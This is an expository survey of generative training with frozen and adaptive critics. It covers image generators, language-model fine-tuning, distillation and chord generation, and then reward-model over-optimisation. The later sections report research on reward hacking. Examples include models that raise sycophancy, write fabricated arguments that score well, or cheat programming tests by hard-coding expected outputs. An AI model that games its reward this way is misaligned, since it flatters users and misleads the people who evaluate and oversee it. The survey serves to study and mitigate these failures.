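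In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) show that matching photographs on the features of a single network, even a modern one, can leave visible errors. They replaced the Fréchet distance with a maximum mean discrepancy that uses a Gaussian kernel, which compares more than means and covariances, and trained the large pMF on DINOv2 features alone. They checked the result with a different distance, scaled so that validation photographs score 1.00, and the generator went from 1.81 to 1.01. One of its lizards became hard to tell from a photograph, but its typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys.

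They therefore trained with ten frozen networks and shifted weight towards whichever ones still separated generated images most clearly from real ones. In a 100-step test, this barely changed the average score over 14 networks compared with equal weights (1.88 against 1.90), but it lowered the worst score from 4.06 to 3.49. Lowering the worst score makes sense if viewers judge an image by its most obvious fault.

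After full training, the average distance fell from 2.08 to 1.20 on the ten networks in the loss, and from 1.98 to 1.54 on four others. Adding frozen critics improved the images even as measured by networks outside the loss, though by less than the training scores suggest. The generator can still exploit any blind direction that all ten share. An adaptive critic could in principle find such a direction, if its architecture can represent the difference. Neither kind of critic's score can show that no blind directions remain, because the generator was trained to improve that score.

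### How different a held-out critic has to be

A held-out critic can reveal when training scores are improving but the images are not, but only if it detects flaws that the critics in the loss miss. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues optimised their selection of faces for Inception alone, yet the distance on ResNet-50 features also fell by 37%. Anyone using ResNet-50 as the held-out critic would have concluded that the faces had improved.

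A recent one-step generator shows the same weakness in Inception. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, first train a network to remove a fixed amount of noise from photographs, then match feature distributions using ConvNeXt and a variant of MAE. They left FD-loss's 0.72 out of their comparison because that generator had optimised the Fréchet distance directly. Their own FID of 1.19 is also better than that of real photographs, even though they didn't use Inception in training. Across five networks outside the loss, including Inception, the average ratio is 7.10. Inception's ratio is about 0.7, so the other four average nearly 9. ConvNeXt and Inception are both ImageNet classifiers, which probably explains why matching ConvNeXt's features also lowered FID so much.

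Feng and colleagues' four held-out networks vary in this respect. The scores improved on DINOv2, RADIO and SigLIP, which are general-purpose image encoders like most of those in the loss. SigLIP is not entirely independent, because the starting generator had trained on its successor. The fourth network compresses images for the FLUX image generator, so it has to preserve the detail needed to rebuild them. The distance on its features did not improve: it was 1.35 before and 1.36 after.

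Feng and colleagues also used PickScore, a network that predicts which images people will prefer. The new generator's image scored higher than the starting generator's in 71.2% of matched pairs, and the new generator scored higher than real photographs in 63.6% of categories. They count this as a success, but it means that PickScore's scores depend on something other than realism, perhaps cleaner composition or stronger colours. A higher PickScore therefore can't confirm that images have become more like photographs. Yang and colleagues' human judges had preferred real photographs to the starting generator's images, and a similar study of the new generator would be a better test.

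## Language models trained to match the features of reference text

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In ordinary training, it learns to give a high probability to each next token in real text. Its loss is the *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model always continues real text during this training, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike any it trained on.

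In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) proposed a loss computed on the model's own continuations. Like FD-loss for images, it compares average features from a frozen network. They call the method *energy-based fine-tuning* (EBFT), where fine-tuning means further training of a model already trained on a large body of text.

### A reward with two terms

The model receives a context $c$, such as a programming problem and the first lines of its solution, and writes several short completions $\hat y$. A frozen copy of the model then reads the context together with each completion. Its activations at the last token, from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, form the feature vector $\varphi_c(\hat y)$. The loss is

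$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_c \left\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \text{model}}\,\varphi_c(\hat y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{reference}}\,\varphi_c(y) \right\|^2$$

This is moment matching with means only, done separately for each context. A context normally comes with a single reference completion, so the second average is unknown. Replacing it with the features of that one reference adds a constant to the loss on average, so the average gradient does not change.

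Gradients can't pass through a choice of tokens as they can through the pixels of an image. Jelassi and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which gives each completion a reward and makes highly rewarded completions more likely. The reward that corresponds to the loss is

$$r(\hat y) = 2\,\varphi_c(\hat y) \cdot \varphi_c(y) \;-\; 2\,\varphi_c(\hat y) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \text{model}}\,\varphi_c(\tilde y)$$

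The first part, the alignment term, is high when the completion resembles the reference. The second, the diversity term, subtracts the completion's average resemblance to the model's other completions for the same context.

Suppose a programming problem has two correct solutions, a loop and a one-line expression, and 60% of reference solutions use the loop. Let the two have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, so that the dot product is 1 for two solutions of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If the model writes the loop with probability $q$, the average rewards are

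$$r(\text{loop}) = 1.2 - 2q, \qquad r(\text{one line}) = 0.8 - 2(1-q)$$

A model that writes the loop 90% of the time gets a reward of −0.6 for the loop and +0.6 for the one-line version, so training moves it back towards the one-line version. The two rewards are equal at $q = 0.6$, the proportion of loops in the references. Without the diversity term, the loop would always get 1.2 and the one-line version 0.8, so the model would end up writing only loops.

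Jelassi and colleagues tried either halving the diversity term or removing it. With either change, when the feature loss was the only loss, cross-entropy on held-out text rose during training instead of falling. They give conflicting accounts of whether the feature distance also rose. Adding ordinary cross-entropy training with a weight of 0.1 kept the held-out cross-entropy from rising.

In their main experiments, though, the diversity term penalizes only exact repeats, which is less than the formula suggests. They whiten the features, as AdvFD does for images, but they estimate the necessary matrix from only four completions, while each feature vector has thousands of entries. Whitening then makes any four different completions exactly perpendicular, however similar their meanings. According to their derivation, the diversity penalty is 0 for a completion that occurs once among the four,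 4/3 for one that occurs twice, and 2 for one that fills all four places. Two loops that differ in one variable name therefore count as completely different, so the term wouldn't stop a model from writing a loop every time in slightly different words.

### Results on code and translation

In their main experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100,000 programming problems with reference solutions. The model wrote eight-token completions, starting at every eighth token of the reference text. They compared EBFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with reinforcement learning that rewards a program for passing all its unit tests. They trained with each method for two passes through the data.

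In the table, "first choice" is the share of test problems solved when the model always picks its most likely token, averaged over three benchmarks. "Any of 16" is the share solved by at least one of 16 sampled attempts.

| Training | First choice | Any of 16 | Cross-entropy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.484 | 0.715 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.483 | 0.728 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
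| Unit tests | 0.535 | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 0.548 | 0.771 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT was slightly more accurate than training on unit tests, although it never ran a program. It also predicted held-out solutions better than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains for exactly that. (The paper's more detailed results give cross-entropies of 0.326 for EBFT, 0.408 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.806 for unit tests, which are different values in the same order.)

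Unit tests check what a program does and not how it is written, so a model can satisfy them while its text drifts away from the reference solutions. That probably explains part of the rise in cross-entropy to 0.774. But training on tests doesn't always raise cross-entropy that much. Jelassi and colleagues ran this baseline without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and when it started from a model that had already had one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, cross-entropy rose only from 0.301 to 0.389.

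The comparison also does not account for compute. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning took half an hour on one graphics processor. A pass of EBFT took about 36 hours with code that its developers had not fully optimised, and a pass of training on unit tests took 28 hours on two processors.

On raw Python code without problems or tests, EBFT again beat ordinary fine-tuning on accuracy, by 0.548 to 0.504. But the two methods ended with almost the same feature distance (0.320 and 0.321) and cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501), so a closer match to the reference features can't explain the higher accuracy. Perhaps the model benefits simply from training on its own continuations.

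For translation, the reinforcement-learning baseline was rewarded by BLEU, a score that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, served as a held-out critic. When both methods started from a fine-tuned model, the baseline scored higher than EBFT on BLEU (0.195 against 0.185) but lower on COMET (0.724 against 0.734). The differences are small, but one would expect this pattern if the baseline had partly fitted BLEU, its own critic.

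Jelassi and colleagues also varied the feature network. The two changes that hurt most were removing whitening and averaging the features over all tokens instead of using the last token's. Giving the feature network random weights hurt only modestly, and replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference. A random network has learned nothing about code, but it still maps different texts to different vectors, and probably similar texts to similar ones. Much of EBFT's benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on features that capture meaning.

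### Whether rich features can be fooled

Jelassi and colleagues write that the feature loss "cannot be fooled" by a model that matches some statistics and diverges elsewhere. They say this holds if the features are rich enough that equal averages imply equal distributions, and they only hypothesise that their own features come close to meeting that condition.

The condition, taken exactly, fails for any finite list of features when there are enough possible samples. EBFT has a few thousand features and Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so the guarantee fails even for completions of a single token. There are about $10^{41}$ possible completions of eight tokens. So for every context, some wrong distributions have exactly the right feature averages.

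As with the theorems about GANs, this doesn't show that training would find one of them, and the cross-entropy results suggest that it didn't. Cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so it has no such blind directions. A model that was exploiting its features should have become worse at predicting real text. The 0.207 in the table partly reflects a cross-entropy term in the loss, but when Jelassi and colleagues trained on the feature loss alone, cross-entropy still fell from 0.338 to about 0.25, below the 0.289 of ordinary fine-tuning.

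The paper attributes this result to whitening. When the model is already close to the data, the ideal whitened loss approximates a relaxed form of the divergence that cross-entropy training reduces. But the whitening matrix is estimated from four completions, so the approximation must be rough, and the explanation is therefore plausible but not established.

Cross-entropy has a weakness as a held-out critic because it depends only on the probability the model gives to real text. Suppose a model began to answer with nonsense 5% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. The cross-entropy of a whole answer would rise by $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05. Over 200 tokens, that is less than 0.0003 per token, which is too little to notice. Running the programs would detect the problem, since nonsense fails the tests. EBFT improved the success rate of single sampled attempts from 0.424 to 0.510, which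 agrees with the cross-entropy result.

The evidence covers only mild optimisation, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, completions of eight tokens and two passes through the data. The feature distance stayed lower at completion lengths well beyond eight tokens, so the model hadn't merely fitted short fragments. But Jelassi and colleagues report no deliberate search for text that gets worse while matching the reference features better, and such a search exposed Fréchet hacking in images.

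### A discriminator for a student model

Other researchers have revived the adaptive critic for language models. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used one for *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but not the probabilities behind it. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer. It reads a prompt $x$ and a whole response, gives a single score $D$, and trains to minimise

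$$-\log \sigma\bigl(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The student trains by reinforcement learning to raise its own score. Like the relativistic loss that restored the missing digit combinations on StackedMNIST, this loss compares each generated sample with a real one. Replacing it with a loss that scores responses separately lowered the smallest student's result from 48.9 to 47.9.

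Those results are scores from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, acting as judge. On the main test set, the method raised the score of a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters from 50.0 to 52.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses raised it to 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, ordinary fine-tuning did not improve this student's score, while adversarial training raised it by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Human judges also preferred the adversarial students in over half of the comparisons and rejected them in under 30%, with few exceptions.

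Ye and colleagues tested what happens if the discriminator stops learning. They trained a discriminator on the output of a finished student, froze it, and used its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, the student showed no such change over the full run of about 2,400 steps.

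The form of the loss helps to explain the difference. The best possible discriminator is, up to a constant,

$$D^*(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{student}}$ is the distribution of student responses on which the discriminator trained. If that student almost never wrote 1,300 tokens, the discriminator had few examples from which to learn that such responses are bad, and its score for them was largely a guess. An adaptive discriminator receives examples as soon as the student starts to produce them.

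If the discriminator stays optimal as the student changes, the student's average reward equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from student to teacher. Omissions then incur only a small penalty, as they did for the generator that drew churches without people. A student that leaves out a fifth of the teacher's responses and otherwise matches them loses only $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, while the penalty for writing something the teacher never would has no upper limit.

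Ye and colleagues saw this preference in a toy experiment, where the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could form only one. The adversarial student concentrated on peaks it could match, while the ordinary student spread over all of them. Ye and colleagues consider this concentration an advantage, and for a small student it may well be. But GPT-4o scored each response separately, so its scores wouldn't reveal a loss of variety.

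The method also depends on training the discriminator before the main stage begins. Without this warm-up, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 of ordinary fine-tuning and well below the 50.8 of the full method. *SODA* (2026), which presents a later distillation method, also lists this warm-up as a requirement. Ye and colleagues chose which saved version of each student to report by its GPT-4o score, considering only versions whose responses had an acceptable length. That length filter could hide some of the fault they were testing for.

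### A critic that forgets old tricks

An adaptive critic, unlike a frozen one, can forget what it has learned. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, ran into this problem with RARO, a method for teaching a model to reason from examples of experts' answers. A single language model plays both generator and critic. As critic, it reads a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the generator, but doesn't see the reasoning behind the generator's answer. It then reasons in words before choosing which answer is the expert's or declaring a tie.

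In the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for a correct pick, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong pick, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it gives its pick less than a 55% chance of being correct. The generator earns 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. A generator that has become as good as the expert therefore gets a steady reward instead of one that depends on the critic's guesses.

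| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% | (no checker exists) |

The mathematics results partly reflect the critic's ability to compare answers, since the expert's answer in each pair is correct and the critic can declare a tie when the two agree. The critic can't use this shortcut for poetry, but another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems.

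Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of all the generator's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the generator learned to cycle through a set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. The critic's rewards swung wildly after about 300 steps, and eventually it declared a tie every time. The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about what ordinary fine-tuning achieves. A critic that had to answer without reasoning first also eventually declared only ties.

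The formula for $D^*$ shows why the discriminator is likely to forget. Once a student abandons a trick, $p_{\text{student}}$ falls for that kind of response, and the discriminator is no longer trained to mark it down. Keeping old examples in its training data prevents this. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies the same problem in Ye and colleagues' method and shows that the reward depends explicitly on which student responses the discriminator trains against. It adds persistent comparisons to steady the reward, while the student still learns from fresh responses.

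RARO was not fully stable, even with its store of old answers. On poetry, both players' rewards oscillated during training, and so did the quality of the poems, although the overall trend was upward. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages. They leave open whether the oscillations reflect real differences of taste between equally good poems or a fault in the training.

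### Chords that fit but never change

The clearest measurements of variety come from music. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play chords to a live melody. It uses the same kind of network as a language model, but its tokens are chords. Its main reward comes from frozen networks that score how well the chords and melody fit together. A model trained on that reward tends to repeat a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues penalised any chord played more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords. One of the 12 musicians who tried an earlier system, trained with such rewards and penalties, complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

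Their remedy, GAPT, adds a discriminator trained to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. The discriminator receives the chords without the melody. In the table, "fit" is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and "variety" estimates how many distinct patterns the chord sequences contain.

| Chords | Fit | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
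| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Discriminator reads chords (GAPT) | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Discriminator reads chords and melody | 0.467 | 23.5 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the chords fit any worse, and the gain held when Wu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. A discriminator with access to the melody did worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised pairs of melody and chords, much as BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training images. If they are right, giving a critic more information doesn't help when the critic uses it to recognise the training set.

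After a warm-up, GAPT trains its discriminator only when the discriminator's recent rewards to the model exceed a threshold, which corresponds to giving the model's chords about a 63% chance of being real. The discriminator trained in only 67 of 1,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues limit its training because a discriminator that becomes too strong relative to the model gives the model no useful signal.

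With the hand-written penalties removed and the discriminator kept, the model began to produce sequences that broke the basic format of the music, such as chords without a proper beginning and continuation. No real song contains these, so they should be easy to recognise as fake. As with CycleGAN's hidden patterns, the discriminator may have failed to detect them, or it may have given them low scores that the other reward outweighed. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences brought back valid music, with a fit of 0.488 and a variety of 25.1.

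## Reward models that score answers by learned features

Developers more often train a language model to maximise a score than to match the features of reference text. The score comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's judgements to give each answer a number. Both methods rely on features of the answers, but they have different effects on qualities that the features leave out.

### What matching features guarantees

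Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to learn tasks such as driving by watching an expert, because even good drivers can't write down exactly how they weigh speed against safety. They described each situation $s$ by a list of features $\varphi(s)$, such as whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in, and assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \varphi(s)$ with unknown weights $w$.

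A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the total reward it can expect over time, with each step counting for slightly less than the one before. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of feature totals that policy $\pi$ can expect, discounted in the same way. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If its feature totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then

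$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \|w\|\,\varepsilon$$

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. A policy that matches the expert's features therefore does almost as well as the expert under any weights of moderate size, so there is no need to find the true weights.

Now suppose the true reward is $w \cdot \varphi(s) + u(s)$, where $u$ is a part that the features don't capture. Write $U(\pi)$ for the discounted total of $u$ under policy $\pi$, and $U_E$ for the expert's. The difference in value becomes

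$$w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E) + (U(\pi) - U_E)$$

and matching limits only the first term. If passengers dislike hard braking and no feature records it, a policy can match the expert perfectly and still brake hard at every junction. Abbeel and Ng point out that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest size of $u$. But that limit holds for any policy, including one that has never observed the expert, so matching gives no protection here.

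Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy in rounds. Each round starts by finding new weights for a fixed set of features, choosing the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy that maximises the reward with those weights. The process stops when the margin falls to $\varepsilon$, and a suitable random mixture of the policies matches the expert.

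### One score to maximise

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the answer that somebody preferred. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

and training adjusts the scores $r$ to fit the labels. The network's last layer computes $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a list of internal activations. The score is thus another weighted sum of features, although here the network learns both the features and the weights.

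Training a language model against a fixed score is like stopping Abbeel and Ng's procedure after one round. A policy from a single round may overdo whatever the weights reward. Later rounds correct this with new weights, but a frozen reward model's weights never change. If people tended to prefer the longer answer in each pair, the reward model may give length a positive weight. A language model that matches features would stop at the average length of the reference answers, but one that maximises the score can gain from every extra sentence.

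The score also discards most of what the network computes. Any change in $h$ at right angles to $w$ leaves the score the same, and $h$ typically contains thousands of numbers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward as a lossy compression of what people want, in which very different answers share one score. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed reward model scores equally. (*Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing what the score should measure.)

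### A quality that the reward omits

Suppose a writer divides one unit of effort between polishing an answer's style, $a$, and checking its facts, $b$, so that $a + b = 1$. The true value of the answer is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, but the reward is only $\sqrt{a}$. The table shows the path of an optimiser that starts with most of the effort on facts.

| Effort on style | Effort on facts | Reward | True value |
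|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reward rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because style had received too little effort, and then falls below where it started. The true value is 1 at the reward's optimum, although 1.41 was possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that when everything people value competes for limited resources and optimisation settles at a final state, any valued attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could give up a little more of that attribute, spend the freed resources on something the reward counts, and score higher.

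In the example the damage is limited because effort can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, for any minimum value we choose, the achievable states that meet it must lie in a bounded region, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For instance, suppose the true value is $-e^{-a} - e^{-b}$ with $a + b = 1$, and $b$ can fall as low as −5. The best possible value is −1.21, but maximising $a$ alone gives −148.

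They propose two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser from changing attributes that the reward omits, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard to enforce when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is to keep updating the reward, each time rewarding whatever people would currently gain most from. In the first example, with $a$ at 0.1, a little more effort on style adds about three times as much value as the same effort on facts. The advantage disappears when $a$ reaches 0.5, so the reward should change at that point. Updating the reward works if the optimiser moves slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources.

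The theorem depends on resources being scarce. In the example, accuracy falls only because any effort put into style is taken from the effort put into facts. A language model can often improve its tone without making its answers less accurate, so whether a quality left out of the reward gets worse depends on how training changes the model's answers.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the language model close to the version they started with. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model's distribution over answers to a prompt and $\pi$ the trained model's. Training then maximises

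$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}$, is the average over the trained model's answers of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, substitute $\pi_0 = Z\pi^* e^{-r/\beta}$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

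For any two answers, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1, and ideal training keeps their relative frequency the same as in the starting model. So a quality that the reward model can't detect declines only if answers with higher rewards tend to have less of it.

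Suppose a reward model gives 1 to confident answers and 0 to hesitant ones. The starting model writes equal numbers of both, and 60% of its confident answers and 80% of its hesitant ones are correct. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the share of confident answers rises to 88%, and overall accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. A weaker penalty can bring accuracy closer to 60% but not below it. If confident and hesitant answers had been equally accurate, accuracy wouldn't have changed. More generally, as the penalty weakens, the average of any quality changes at a rate proportional to its covariance with the reward among the model's current answers.

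This result is much milder than the one for omitted attributes, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser can choose any achievable state, while the penalised optimum only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

The protection weakens quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. A worthless answer might exploit a flaw in the reward model and score 2 points above ordinary answers, but the starting model writes it only once in a million times. With $\beta = 0.5$, training makes it about 55 times as likely, but still rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, its frequency relative to ordinary answers grows by a factor of almost 500 million, so the trained model gives it nearly every time.

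### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised answers against these models.

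They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(A - B\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(A' - B' \log d)$$

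The constants depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the score that the optimiser maximises keeps rising. All the gain is lost when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under the first formula, or about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

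Random errors in the scores don't explain the decline on their own. If a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer scoring 4 above average would have a true reward about 2 above average. Selecting harder would still raise the true reward, by half as much as the score. For the true reward to fall, the reward model's errors must be systematic, so that among the top-scoring answers a higher score goes with lower quality. An omitted quality suffers in penalised training under the same condition.

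Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same reward model did not produce more over-optimisation. The divergence penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

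Methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much additional preference data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add only about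 three quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Their theory explains the slow growth by comparing optimisation to picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is typically about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. The theory assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, whereas a real reward model generalises through its features. The close fit is therefore somewhat surprising, and the theory may not be the right explanation.

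In the theory, an ideal reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Maximising that score never lowers the true reward on average, however few comparisons there are. With too little data, the gains merely level off. The true reward declines, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, only if the reward model also overrates some unfamiliar answers.

In both sets of experiments, the true reward is the output of a network, the gold model, so the experiments can't reveal any flaws in that model. People might therefore see the decline begin earlier than these curves suggest.

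### Information that the score leaves out

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a reward model often computes the features needed to recognise an answer that exploits it but doesn't use them in its score.

The reward model stayed frozen while two other networks trained. The Hacker, a language model, learned to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The Auditor, a small classifier, learned to tell good answers from exploitative ones using the reward model's activations just before the final score. The Hacker also earned reward for escaping detection, and the Auditor kept training on new exploits and a store of old ones that it had missed.

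For the test, Beigi and colleagues used 500 good and 500 exploitative answers, all with reward scores above 0.85. GPT-4 judged the same answers from their text.

| Method | Average score, good answers | Average score, exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's two averages are close because Beigi and colleagues chose only high-scoring answers. The Auditor's result is more informative because it shows that the reward model's activations, the Auditor's only input, contained information missing from the final score.

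But part of that information may be about who wrote the answers. The good answers came from a preference dataset and the exploitative ones came from the Hacker, so the Auditor could have succeeded partly by recognising the Hacker's style. GPT-4's scores suggest that the two groups also differed in quality. In a separate test, the Auditor ranked a good answer above an exploitative one 82% of the time on average, so it separated them less completely than the table suggests.

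Beigi and colleagues also checked whether the Auditor might have learned another shortcut. They had selected its training examples partly by how far the activations moved in the direction that usually leads from rejected answers to preferred ones, so it might have learned to rely on that direction. On a test where the direction was misleading, the Auditor's success rate fell only from 82% to 79%.

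### Comparing the remedies

In a more practical test, Beigi and colleagues checked whether the Auditor improves training. They multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer was good. Good answers kept about 80% of their reward, and exploitative ones kept 5 to 7%. The table gives their results for this method and several other remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. *Sycophancy* is how often the model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. *Gaming* is how often it cheats on programming tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. "Problems solved" refers to tests the model did not have during training.

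| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With divergence penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on disputed answers | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
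| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The divergence penalty lowered sycophancy and helpfulness together, much as stopping early would.

An ensemble averages the scores of several independently trained reward models. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but not those that all of them share. If every model is trained on ratings from the same people, and those people favor answers that agree with them, all the models will overrate flattery.

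The method in the fifth row uses disagreement within an ensemble to find answers that probably fool a reward model, then retrains the model on them. It preserved more helpfulness than every other method except the Auditor. But Beigi and colleagues argue that it misses exploits that the reward models score alike, because the models share the biases of their training data. Feng and colleagues' ten frozen image critics had the same limitation.

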